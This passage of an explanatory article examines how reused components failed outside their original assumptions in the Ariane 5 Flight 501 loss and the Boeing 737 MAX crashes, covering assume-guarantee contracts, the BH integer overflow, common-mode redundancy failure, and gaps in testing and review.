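# Reusing components outside their original assumptions: the Ariane 5 and Boeing 737 MAX failures

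## What does it mean to reuse a component outside its assumptions?

Component reuse means using a part made for one system in another. The part can be a device, a piece of software, a control function or a trained model. Reuse saves time and money, and it often makes the new system safer, because years of operation expose faults that people can then fix. But reuse can fail when a part depends on a condition that the old system always satisfied, so that nobody had a reason to check it, and the new system does not satisfy it. This kind of failure contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

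### The two failures

Ariane 5 was a European satellite launcher, the successor to Ariane 4. On its maiden flight, Flight 501, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of roughly 3,700 metres. No one died. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) cites media reports of an uninsured loss of half a billion dollars. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traced the failure to the inertial reference system, or SRI, which measures the launcher's attitude and motion. The SRI's software came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, and it worked only while an internal variable related to horizontal velocity stayed below a fixed limit. The variable had always stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off,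 and the rocket lost its guidance.

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of Boeing's 737. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. On both flights a sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In response, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. When Boeing assessed the danger of such a malfunction, it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared that assumption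 with data from both accident flights and from an earlier Lion Air flight, on which a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely. The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Both failures had causes besides a false assumption. The Ariane board held that the numerical error ended the mission only because the specification also required the SRI's processor to shut down after any such error. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in Indonesia's final report on the first MAX crash. AIN (2022) reported that the NTSB agreed with Ethiopia's investigators about MCAS's role in the second crash but disputed their conclusion that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. Still, the assumption about pilots is clearly part of the official explanation. Indonesia's investigators, whose report is quoted in AirlineRatings'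 *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that the assumptions about crew response, coupled with the repeated MCAS activations, "turned out to be incorrect".

### Components, environments and contracts

Engineers who study this problem define a component as a part that people can move from one system to another, and its environment as everything it interacts with, including the vehicle, other equipment and people. The SRI's environment therefore included the rocket's flight path, and MCAS's environment included the sensor that supplied its data and the pilots who had to deal with its errors.

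An assumption is a condition on the environment that must hold for the component's guarantee to apply. The guarantee is what the maker claims the component will do whenever the assumptions hold. Write the two down as a pair, attach the pair to the component, and the result is a contract. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compare a contract to the information that usually goes into a datasheet. (Contracts also have a formal notation, which allows engineers to calculate with them, but the plain idea is enough to follow both failures.)

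Suppose a manufacturer sells a lift cable rated for 1,000 kg. The manufacturer guarantees that the cable will hold, assuming the total weight hanging from it never exceeds 1,000 kg. A builder hangs a 400 kg car from it, which leaves 600 kg for passengers, and puts up a sign limiting the lift to eight people. That limit adds a new assumption, that passengers weigh no more than 75 kg on average.

If the contract for a lift cable covers loads only up to 1,000 kg, a load of 1,100 kg may snap the cable, or the cable may hold, since manufacturers usually leave a margin. Neither outcome would breach the contract. A system can therefore fail even though every component in it has behaved as its maker said it would. Flight 501 was close to a pure example. The Ariane board described the two SRI units as "still healthy" when they switched themselves off, and noted that the supplier had only followed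 the specification it received.

The contract also lets engineers reuse the cable elsewhere. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on a software tool for contract-based design, gives the standard definition: a component implements a contract if it meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Because the definition covers every such environment, an engineer who wants to install the same cable in another building doesn't need to repeat the manufacturer's work on steel. She adds up the weights and compares the total with 1,000. In *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, Cimatti and Tonetta list the "principled reuse" of existing components among the goals of designing with contracts.

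Contracts also serve a commercial purpose. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) starts from the need to separate responsibilities precisely when many firms in a long supply chain build a modern system together. Under a contract, the maker of a part is responsible for the guarantee, and whoever installs it is responsible for making sure the assumption holds. If nobody has written the assumption down, the installer does not know there is anything to check, and the maker may never learn that the part is being used in a different system.

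Writing a contract is hard because an environment has endlessly many features, and its writer has to pick out those that matter. A weight limit is an obvious choice for a cable, but it takes more thought to see that a navigation unit depends on how quickly its rocket picks up horizontal speed.

### Four things that engineers reuse

In software, "reuse" usually means running the same code in a new machine. But engineers also reuse designs and functions, which define what a system should do and how its parts connect, and may build them afresh. They also reuse requirements, which are statements of what a system must do, and safety analyses, which are documents used to argue from stated premises that a system is safe enough. Each depends on different assumptions. Old code depends on the values and timing of its inputs. An old requirement depends on the belief that somebody still needs what it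 specifies, and an old safety analysis depends on the belief that the system it describes is still the one being built.

Ariane 5 reused both code and a requirement from Ariane 4, and the failure depended on both. The code that failed belonged to the alignment function, which sets the SRI's orientation while the rocket stands on the pad. On Ariane 4, a requirement then more than ten years old kept this function running for some 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons", according to the board. If the engineers had dropped the requirement and kept the code, the alignment function would have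 stopped at lift-off and the calculation that failed would never have run in flight.

With the MAX, by contrast, Boeing reused a design and parts of a safety analysis, so the common claim that it "copied" MCAS from another aircraft is too loose. A function of that name was already flying on a military tanker that Boeing had developed from its 767. The fullest public review of what Boeing carried over comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the MCAS design rested on "data, architecture, and assumptions" from an earlier aircraft configuration, and that Boeing had not examined closely enough, at the level of the whole aircraft, whether they still fitted. Boeing also reused parts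 of the previous 737 generation's system safety assessment, the analysis meant to show that the system as built meets its safety requirements. None of this amounts to copying code, and the JATR stressed "important differences in function and implementation" between the tanker's MCAS and the MAX's.

The distinction between reused code and a reused analysis matters in practice, because testers can run old code in new conditions. After the Ariane accident, investigators ran the SRI software on a computer with the real trajectory of Flight 501 and reproduced the failure. The same test with a predicted trajectory could have revealed it before the launch. To test a reused analysis, someone has to reread it, find its premises, and check whether each one still holds for the new aircraft and its crews.

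### How an assumption escapes notice

People can overlook an assumption in three ways. Each needs a different remedy, so it helps to sort the evidence from both failures by how the assumption was overlooked.

In the simplest case, nobody states the assumption. The partners in the Ariane 5 project agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system (SRI), and the SRI's specification listed no restrictions on its use. The inquiry board thought that stating such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

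An assumption can also be written down where reviewers do not look. As Jézéquel and Meyer point out, the requirement that the SRI variable fit within its limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. The board similarly reported that several partners had agreed to the assumption, and that the volume of documentation unintentionally hid it from outside reviewers. On the MAX, Boeing's engineers recorded assumptions in internal "coordination sheets", separate from the database that held many of the system's requirements. The JATR concluded that this made the assumptions less visible. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the sheets. More documentation would not have helped much unless it put the assumptions where the people checking the design would come across them.

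In the remaining case, the assumption is written down, visible and true until a later change makes it false. Suppose the owner of the building refits the lift with mirrors and a stone floor, which increases the weight of the car from 400 kg to 600 kg. The cable is unchanged and the sign still allows eight people, but eight people now bring the load to 1,200 kg. Something similar happened on the MAX. Boeing had long-standing assumptions about how crews respond when an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false reading. After MCAS was added, the same sensor fault could also move the tail, and the JATR found that this invalidated the old assumptions under certain conditions. It also found that Boeing had carried them over from earlier programmes without formal validation, so it is unclear how far they were true even before MCAS. The remedy in this case is to recheck an assumption whenever something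 related to it changes, even if the component itself has not.

These categories overlap, as the Ariane limit shows. Jézéquel and Meyer treat it as an assumption that went out of date, because the engineers' analysis was right for Ariane 4 but wrong for the new rocket. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board agreed that the variable could not reach the limit on an Ariane 4 flight, but it found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to establish this, and it concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the variable might take after lift-off. The board's account seems safer to follow, since its members had the code and the project documents, while Jézéquel and Meyer were commenting on the board's report. It is also more worrying, because an engineer who does not know why an assumption holds cannot tell which change will break it.

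### What a good service record is evidence of

These assumptions were hard to see partly because the components had worked well. The board presumed that the Ariane 5 team had kept the old alignment requirement because it seemed unwise to alter software that "worked well on Ariane 4". Leaving working software alone is a sensible rule of thumb, since every change can introduce a new fault, but a component's record covers only the conditions in which it has been used.

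Suppose the lift makes 100,000 trips with at most 900 kg on the cable, and the cable never fails. If the trips are independent and alike, we can be 95% confident that the chance of failure on such a trip is below about 3 in 100,000. This record is good evidence about loads up to 900 kg but tells us almost nothing about a load of 1,500 kg. Another million trips at 900 kg would add little evidence about the heavier load.

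An Ariane 4 could not build up enough horizontal velocity to bring the variable near its limit during the 40 seconds that the alignment function kept running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. No number of Ariane 4 flights would have exposed the problem, and the board saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation of the unit for Ariane 5.

Boeing's engineers reasoned in a similar way about MCAS. The JATR observed that they did not regard the function as "new or novel", partly because the tanker already used it. They also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced 737 NG pilots. But some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had come to the MAX directly.

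A component's service record carries over to a new setting to the extent that the old and new environments share the conditions the component depends on. The lift cable will perform as well in a blue building as in a red one because its performance doesn't depend on colour. Someone has to know what the relevant conditions are before relying much on the record. The SRI's suppliers tested it rigorously against environmental factors, beyond the levels they expected on Ariane 5, but they did not test it on Ariane 5's trajectory.

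## How did one number shut down Ariane 5's guidance?

Flight 501 was the first time the inertial reference system (SRI) ran on Ariane 5's trajectory. It worked normally for about 30 seconds after lift-off. Then it failed to convert a number from one format to another, and a little over two seconds later the rocket broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board regarded its account of those seconds as proven "beyond reasonable doubt". The evidence was unusually good because investigators had the telemetry, the software and both SRIs, which searchers had recovered from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad. The SRIs' memories showed what each unit had been doing when it stopped.

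### The equipment that steered the rocket

Ariane 5 steered by tilting the nozzles of its main engine, the Vulcain, and its two solid-fuel boosters to change the direction of their thrust. A flight program on the central on-board computer (OBC) used the rocket's attitude (the direction it points) and motion to calculate how far to tilt each nozzle. The SRI supplied both over a shared data line, the databus.

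An SRI contains accelerometers, which sense changes in velocity, and laser gyros, which sense rotation. Its own computer keeps adding up these measurements to work out the rocket's velocity and angles, much as a person could cross a dark house by counting steps and turns. The method needs no outside reference, but the person has to know where she started and never lose count.

The rocket could not fly without this information, so it carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was on hot standby, running alongside it so that it could take over at once. If the OBC detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby unit, provided that unit was still working.

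### What alignment does, and why it means nothing in flight

Before launch, the alignment function works out which way is down and which way is north. It can do this because the rocket is standing still in a known place. The accelerometers sense only the effect of gravity, which gives the vertical, and the gyros sense only the Earth's rotation, which gives the direction of north. Alignment takes a long time because the sensors are imperfect and the Earth turns by only 15 degrees an hour.

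The calculation assumes that the rocket is not moving, so the software treats any apparent sideways drift as a sensor error. One of the function's internal results, the horizontal bias (BH), is the velocity-related variable that passed its limit on Flight 501. The board describes BH as an indicator of alignment precision over time. On the pad, where the true horizontal velocity is zero, a large BH would suggest a problem with the alignment.

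After lift-off, the alignment function still treats the rocket's real movement as sensor error, so its results become meaningless. BH rises as the rocket gains horizontal speed, and a high value no longer indicates poor alignment.

In a well-known analysis, *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) writes that the OBC received BH and used it to set the nozzles. But the board, which had examined the code, describes BH as internal to a function that "serves no purpose" after liftoff. The board's version is the one to follow, and it means that the rocket had no use for the number that ended the flight.

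The alignment function was still running because the old Ariane 4 requirement kept it on for 50 seconds after the SRI entered flight mode. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before H0, the time of the main engine ignition command. Lift-off came about seven seconds after H0. The function would therefore have stopped about 47 seconds after H0, or 40 seconds after lift-off. The error occurred about ten seconds before that.

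### Why the number did not fit

The SRI's software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Both are ways of storing a number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1.

Sixteen bits can form 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different patterns. In a signed integer, half of these represent −32,768 to −1 and the other half represent 0 to 32,767. A 64-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the position of the point. It can represent numbers more than 300 digits long, though only the first 15 or so digits are exact. Converting it to a 16-bit signed integer therefore works, with some rounding, for values between −32,768 and 32,767, but the integer cannot represent anything larger.

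When the value of BH didn't fit in 16 bits, the SRI's computer raised an Operand Error, a type of exception, which is a signal that interrupts a program when it can't complete an operation normally. A computer could instead keep only the lowest 16 bits, but that would turn 32,768 into −32,768, and the program would carry on with a wildly wrong value. Programmers can prevent an Operand Error like this one by adding code that checks the value before converting it and, for example, substitutes 32,767 for anything higher. The SRI's software protected several comparable conversions but not the one for BH, because the project partners had decided that BH did not need protection.

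Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, points out that a conversion routine may scale its input, so that the integer 32,767 stands for the largest value the designers expect. The size of the integer therefore doesn't show how fast the rocket was moving sideways when BH reached the limit. The limit is not a speed in metres per second, which would be about four times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

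### How safe the old limit looked

The board's public report gives no values of BH, but it contains enough information to estimate how much of the range an Ariane 4 flight might have used. The estimate below is an illustration, not a reconstruction of anything the engineers calculated.

Suppose that BH is proportional to horizontal velocity, and take the board's fivefold difference to mean that at any given moment after lift-off an Ariane 4 has one fifth of an Ariane 5's horizontal velocity. Then 30 seconds after lift-off, when BH on Ariane 5 stood at 100% of the limit, BH on an Ariane 4 would have stood at 20%. The alignment function had another ten seconds to run, and how far BH would have risen in that time depends on the shape of the curve:

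- If velocity grows linearly, as it does under constant acceleration, BH at 40 seconds is 20% × (40/30), or about 27% of the limit.
- If velocity grows with the square of time, because the rocket gradually tips over and its sideways acceleration increases, BH at 40 seconds is 20% × (40/30)², or about 36% of the limit.

On an Ariane 4, the function switched itself off at 40 seconds. By then, BH's integer value would have reached about 8,700 under linear growth or 11,700 under quadratic growth, and the limit was 32,767. Reaching that limit would have taken 150 seconds under linear growth and 67 seconds under quadratic growth. To reach it within 40 seconds, BH would have had to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

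So the old limit may have been about three or four times the highest value Ariane 4 would produce. The board reports that the partners left some variables unprotected because they were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety", and it would have been reasonable to believe this of BH on Ariane 4. But with a fivefold increase on Ariane 5, BH would have reached 133% or 178% of the limit by the time the alignment function stopped, on the same assumptions.

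The true margin may have been different, since BH does not necessarily follow velocity exactly. But the estimate shows that Ariane 4 could have stayed well within the limit for years and Ariane 5 could still have exceeded it on its first flight.

### From the error to the break-up

The launch team ignited the main engine at 09:33:59 local time, after poor visibility had delayed the countdown by about an hour. The table gives the times in the board's report, plus the lift-off time and the planned end of alignment, which are calculated from them.

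| Time relative to H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The SRIs enter flight mode and the alignment function keeps running |
| 0 s | Command to ignite the main engine |
| about +7 s | Lift-off |
| +36.7 s | The standby SRI stops |
| about +36.75 s | The active SRI stops |
| about +39 s | The rocket begins to break up and its self-destruct system fires |
| about +47 s | The alignment function would have stopped by itself |

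BH passed the limit in the standby unit first. For any exception, the system specification required the SRI to report the failure on the databus, store the details in permanent memory, and shut down its processor. The standby unit did so, which caused no immediate harm because the active unit was still supplying the OBC with correct data.

About 0.05 seconds later, BH passed the same limit in the active unit, which responded in the same way. The short gap may be because two sets of sensors never give exactly the same readings. The OBC could not switch to the standby unit, which had stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The board considered the loss of the mission inevitable from this moment.

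As it failed, the active unit put a diagnostic bit pattern on the databus. Such a pattern can help engineers find out what went wrong, but the OBC processed it as flight data. Whether bits represent an angle or an error code depends on how the receiving program interprets them. Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld who reviewed the debate about the accident in 1998, describes the result as "garbage in, garbage out", because the flight program calculated correctly from numbers that had nothing to do with the rocket's attitude.

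The OBC calculated from those numbers that the rocket had swung far off its proper attitude, although it had been flying normally. It commanded a large correction, and the booster nozzles swivelled to their extreme position, followed slightly later by the main engine's nozzle. The rocket turned abruptly until the angle between its body and the oncoming air was more than 20 degrees, and the force of the air tore the boosters away from the main stage. The broken links to the boosters triggered the rocket's self-destruct system, as designed. The debris fell over about 12 square kilometres.

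In the view of Le Lann, who worked at the French computing research institute INRIA, the designers also made the unstated assumption that a failed SRI would stop transmitting, which engineers call "crash-only" behaviour. Other equipment can detect silence and respond, but if a failed unit keeps transmitting, the receiver needs a way to recognise the transmission as an error message. He argues that the OBC should have had a separate task for handling such messages, so that it could never confuse them with flight data.

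He concedes that this would not have saved Flight 501. With both SRIs stopped, the OBC had no correct attitude data, however it handled the diagnostic pattern. The misreading explains why a rocket that was flying normally suddenly turned side-on to the air, but the rocket had already lost its guidance.

### Why the second SRI gave no protection

Suppose the owner of the lift adds a spare cable of the same type, which takes the load if the main cable snaps. The spare protects passengers against a flaw in one cable, because both cables are unlikely to be badly flawed. It doesn't protect them against a load that is too heavy for that type of cable, because the spare would have to take the whole load after the main cable snapped, and it would snap too.

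Suppose, using invented figures, that each SRI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight from a random hardware fault, and that these faults are independent. The chance of losing both units is then 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the flight produces a value the software cannot handle. Both units run the same software and sense the same flight, so both would stop. The chance of losing both rises to about 101 in 1,000,000, nearly all of it from the shared design. Adding a third identical unit would cut the chance of losing all three to hardware faults to 1 in a billion, but the total risk would still be about 100 in 1,000,000.

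On Flight 501 such a value was almost certain, rather than a 1 in 10,000 chance, because it followed from the rocket's planned trajectory. Le Lann calls such a failure "common mode", meaning that one fault makes every copy fail in the same way.

Software makes common-mode failures especially likely because copies of a program contain the same instructions and don't wear out, whereas one mechanical part can have a hidden crack or wear out sooner than its twin. Leveson argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that all software errors are therefore design errors, and that techniques developed for worn-out hardware, such as duplication, do little against them. She notes that both SRI computers shut themselves down "exactly as they were designed to do" when they encountered the same unexpected value. In most of the five spacecraft losses she compared, the components had met their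 specifications and the accident resulted from how they interacted.

Yet the problem is not limited to software. Le Lann points out that Flight 501 would have failed in the same way if the engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same small space for the result. He suspects that the board would then have called it a hardware design error. He argues that the conversion procedure was correct but nobody had provided enough room for its output, and that choosing the right amount required knowledge of the rocket's flight. This is a fair objection to the label "software bug". It also explains why duplication did not help, since both units had the same limited room for the result.

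Le Lann sees two ways to make redundancy work. Engineers can prove that the design contains no such fault, and then identical units are enough to handle random breakdowns. Or they can use diversified redundancy, in which the units have different designs, so a value that makes one fail may not make another fail. Diversity would have helped on Flight 501 only if the designs had handled BH differently. A second team working from the same specification, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory, might have chosen the same limit for BH.

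Le Lann also thinks two SRIs were too few for another reason. If a faulty unit can transmit wrong values instead of stopping transmission, a computer that receives two conflicting readings can't determine which is right. A majority vote can outvote *f* faulty units only if there are more than 2*f* units in total, so handling one faulty unit takes three. But a vote among three identical SRIs would not have saved Flight 501, as he acknowledges, because all three would have stopped.

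### Why the board called the shutdown fatal

The board listed the Operand Error and the unprotected conversion as the primary technical causes, but it concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Most retellings concentrate on the conversion error. The popular account *a bug and a crash* compares it to an error that might crash a spreadsheet or a word processor.

The rocket would probably have flown on if the SRI had stored a wrong value of BH and continued, or if the exception had halted only the alignment function. That function's results were already meaningless, so another wrong number would not have mattered, and the rest of the software would have kept tracking the rocket's attitude. Instead, the SRI responded to an error in this unneeded function by stopping the whole processor, which cut off information the rocket depended on.

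The SRI also could not restart in flight. It had lost track of the rocket's orientation when it shut down, and the board considered that orientation too difficult to recalculate. The normal way to recover it is to align the unit again, which is slow and works only when the rocket is standing still.

The shutdown rule made sense for hardware faults. A computer with such a fault may keep producing plausible but wrong numbers, so it is safer to shut it down and switch to a healthy unit. The board accepted that a backup can "quite rationally" deal with failures of this kind, but it traced the rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. The rule therefore assumed that an exception in one unit gives no reason to expect the same exception in the other, which is false for design errors. The rule also applied to every kind of exception, so an unprotected calculation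 anywhere in the SRI's software could stop both units, even if its result was unimportant.

The board suggested that the SRIs could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. But if an exception occurred in the attitude calculation itself, those estimates might be wrong, and the unit could send the OBC wrong data. Stopping a doubtful unit may still be better while a healthy standby is available. Once the standby has failed, a doubtful estimate is better than none. On Flight 501 the estimates would probably have been good, because the error was unrelated to the attitude calculation.

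Le Lann argues in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the accident's single root cause was the failure to specify that alignment should stop at lift-off. In his account, every other step in the failure, including the overflow, came after that omission. He jokingly calls the launcher "Ariane 4.5" because, with alignment running after lift-off, Flight 501 tested a launcher halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 that nobody had meant to build. Ladkin is more cautious about single causes, writing that accidents usually have many necessary factors and that removing any one of them would have prevented the accident.

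Ladkin's view fits the evidence better. Protecting the conversion, switching off alignment at lift-off or keeping the processor running would each probably have saved the flight, but they differ in what else they would have prevented. Protecting the conversion deals with one variable, BH. Switching off alignment removes every error that this function could cause in flight. Keeping the processor running after an exception limits the damage from undiscovered errors anywhere in the SRI's software, which is the best reason for the board's emphasis on the shutdown. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), a press notice issued four days after the board's report, lists both switching off alignment and changing the exception rule among the planned repairs.

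## Why did Ariane 5's reviews and tests miss the limit?

Before Flight 501, engineers had examined the conversion that later caused its failure. They knew that the horizontal bias (BH) might not fit into a 16-bit integer, but decided that they could safely leave the conversion unprotected. The project then tested the inertial reference system (SRI) thoroughly, simulated many complete flights on the ground and held reviews at every level, but nobody reconsidered the decision. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board established most of how this happened but explained much less about why.

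### Seven variables at risk

The engineers analysed every operation in the SRI's software that could raise an exception, including conversions from floating-point numbers to integers. They found seven variables that might be too large to convert. They protected four and left three, including BH, unprotected.

Protecting a conversion takes processor time because the computer must run a check each time it performs one. The project had set a target of 80% for the SRI computer's maximum workload, and the board heard that the engineers left some conversions unprotected because of this target. Spare capacity helps a computer deliver its results on schedule. The SRI's base period was one millisecond, so if the computer had to repeat all its work in each period, an 80% load would leave 0.2 milliseconds for anything unexpected.

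The 80% workload target explains why the engineers had to choose which variables to check, but not why they left out BH. They left it out because they believed it would stay well within the limit. The board's public report doesn't give the SRI's actual workload or how much three more checks would have added to it, so it is unclear whether the target really forced them to choose. Le Lann also asks where the 80% figure came from and what anyone had proved about the computer's timing at that load.

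Leveson accepts that a spacecraft computer can't check everything. She thinks the mistake was in the analysis that decided which variables to protect, and the board's findings about BH support her. The engineers may have made this mistake because they thought of BH as a measure of alignment quality. On a stationary rocket, a well-aligned unit should produce a small value, so the margin would look large.

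Project partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave some conversions unprotected. Someone reading the source code would have seen that only some conversions were protected, but would have found no direct reference to the reasons. The board called the assumption behind the decision "essentially obscured, though not deliberately".

### Why alignment kept running

The old requirement to keep alignment running in flight was meant for a hold in the last seconds of the Ariane 4 countdown, which the board described as "rather unlikely". The SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before launch, and five seconds before launch the rocket began operations that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two moments, the team could still launch the same day, provided the SRI had not lost its alignment. Alignment therefore ran for 50 seconds after flight mode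 began, which gave the ground equipment time to regain full control.

The restart feature was useful only before lift-off, since afterwards there is no countdown to restart. The engineers could therefore have met the requirement with a function that stopped after 50 seconds or at lift-off, whichever came first, but they used only the 50-second limit. The board questioned whether alignment should run after lift-off even on a rocket that needs the restart feature. On this view, Ariane 4 already had the flaw, but it was harmless because Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed more slowly.

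Leveson also questions whether Ariane 4 should have had the feature at all. Its designers accepted more complicated software to reduce the risk of launch delays. She concedes that it may have been reasonable for them not to consider how this would affect a later rocket.

The Ariane 5 project kept the function for "commonality", which let Ariane 5 use essentially the same unit as Ariane 4. FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* reports that the project fitted Ariane 4 units to save money, a reason the board's report does not give. Cost and a reluctance to change working software may both have contributed.

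Other spacecraft losses show that neither keeping nor changing old software is safe by default. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999. Its launcher carried a software filter that the manufacturer had found to be unnecessary but had kept for "consistency". An engineer entered a wrong constant for the filter, the launcher lost control of its roll, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. In 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, for four months after they made errors in modifying its command procedures. Leveson concludes that engineers need to analyse the safety of old software in its new system, which is easier if they first remove functions the system doesn't need.

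### Testing without the new trajectory

The partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's specification. The board gives no reason for this, and Leveson calls it a "very strange decision". Ladkin notes that other Ariane 5 requirements described the behaviour that conflicted with the limit on BH. But an engineer working only from the SRI's specification lacked the figures needed to notice the conflict.

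The omission affected testing because testers usually check a unit against its specification. The project qualified its flight control system in four steps: individual equipment, the on-board computer's software, the assembled stages of the rocket, and the complete system. Each step was meant to check what the previous one could not.

The equipment tests could have included Ariane 5's trajectory. A laboratory can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers can put the SRI on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation and feed in simulated accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight. The board judged that this test would have exposed the failure if the supplier had run it, or if the project had run it before accepting the unit.

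Ladkin concludes more generally that testing a unit against its requirements cannot reveal a missing requirement, so he recommends testing the parts together as well. Leveson points to another test that might have helped even without the right trajectory, in which testers feed a unit values outside the expected range and watch how it responds. On the SRI, they would have seen that one excessive value in the alignment function stopped the whole computer. They might still have thought the value impossible in flight, but they would have had a strong reason to check.

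### The simulations and the 1992 decision

The other main opportunity to find the limit came at the project's Functional Simulation Facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations. In these, the flight program sent steering commands to a computer model of the rocket, which calculated the resulting movement and returned it as new sensor data. The engineers simulated the planned trajectory, flights disturbed by variations in the rocket or the atmosphere, and equipment failures. They used much of the real equipment but replaced both SRIs with specially written software.

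The equipment tests used the real SRI but not Ariane 5's trajectory, and the simulations that followed the trajectory did not include the real SRI. Even if done carefully, neither could show how the real SRI would behave on that trajectory. The project did connect real SRIs to the on-board computer in some other tests, but the inquiry board understood these to cover only electrical connections and basic communication.

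The board's report describes simulations of Ariane 5's nominal trajectory, and the shortcoming it identifies is that they didn't include the real inertial reference systems (SRIs). The report doesn't support Leveson's claim that the simulations used Ariane 4 trajectory data.

The project had originally intended to include them. Engineers considered two ways of doing so. They could put the SRI on a moving table and replace only its accelerometer signals, which was accurate but expensive, or they could replace the gyro signals as well, which was cheaper. Either method would have run the SRI's complete software. The project chose the cheaper one, then reversed the decision in 1992 for four reasons:

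- The SRIs should count as fully qualified by the equipment tests.
- The on-board computer's navigation software needed very precise SRI measurements, and the electronics that produced the test signals could not achieve that precision.
- Engineers could simulate failures of an SRI only with a model, not with a real unit.
- The facility's simulation ran in steps of six milliseconds and the SRI in steps of one, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

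The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of a system test, which is to check whether the whole system works in its particular application. It would have preferred a less accurate simulation that included the SRIs, because engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance by other means.

A rough calculation supports the board. In the previous section's estimate, BH reached 133% or 178% of its limit by the time alignment was due to stop. If the test signals had understated the horizontal velocity by 20%, a very large error for a navigation unit, BH would still have reached 106% or 142%. The difference in time steps would have mattered even less, because BH would have changed by less than 0.05% in six milliseconds as it approached the limit.

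The need to simulate failures justified building a model of the SRI, but not using it in every run. Engineers could have simulated the planned trajectory with real SRIs and used the model for failures. The remaining reason for using the model was the belief that equipment tests had already qualified the SRIs. Under the board's rule, a simulator may replace real equipment only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered everything. To make that check, engineers would have had to find out whether anyone had tested the SRI on Ariane 5's trajectory.

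The test needed to catch the error was a normal flight along the planned trajectory, and the project had once planned to run such flights with the real SRIs. Two generally sound warnings about testing therefore apply less here. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to name a test that would have caught the error, and much harder to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. Le Lann doubts that testing can ever cover a complex system completely, and calls Flight 501 a "rather costly" continuation of an incomplete testing procedure.

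### What the reviewers did not see

The board regarded reviews as the most important protection against failure. External experts and all the major partners took part in them, and a programme of this size resolves thousands of potential problems this way. The board acknowledged that this type of design error is hard to spot, but still counted the review process as a contributing factor because the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the SRI's software, noticed that the tests could not reveal those limits, or realised what might happen if alignment ran in flight.

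An unprotected conversion is harmless if the value stays small, and a function that produces useless results in flight is harmless if nothing uses them. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to consider both facts together with the new trajectory and the rule that any exception stops the processor. Leveson thinks reviewers were unlikely to do this when the specification didn't include the trajectory.

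Leveson also suspects that some reviewers merely ticked off completed checks, because the board recommended that future reviews examine the substance of arguments. This is a reasonable inference, but not a finding. The board doesn't describe what kinds of review took place, and Leveson complains that its report contains almost nothing about the project's organisation and communication. The board had to determine the causes, judge the tests and recommend repairs, and it reported just over five weeks after starting work.

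The board identified one attitude that helps explain the lack of curiosity about BH. People on the project had taken the view that software "should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". An engineer who believes this has little reason to ask how the software works once it has a long record on Ariane 4 and the equipment has passed its tests. The board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct. Le Lann agrees and would extend that assumption to hardware and the overall system design.

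### What kind of error was it?

Specialists have disagreed ever since about how to classify the failure. In the magazine column *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) collected five interpretations he had heard and attributed each to a profession.

| Type of error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Programming | The code did not handle a number too large for its format |
| Design | A software exception shut down a processor that was working correctly |
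| Requirements | Alignment continued after lift-off although Ariane 5 did not need it |
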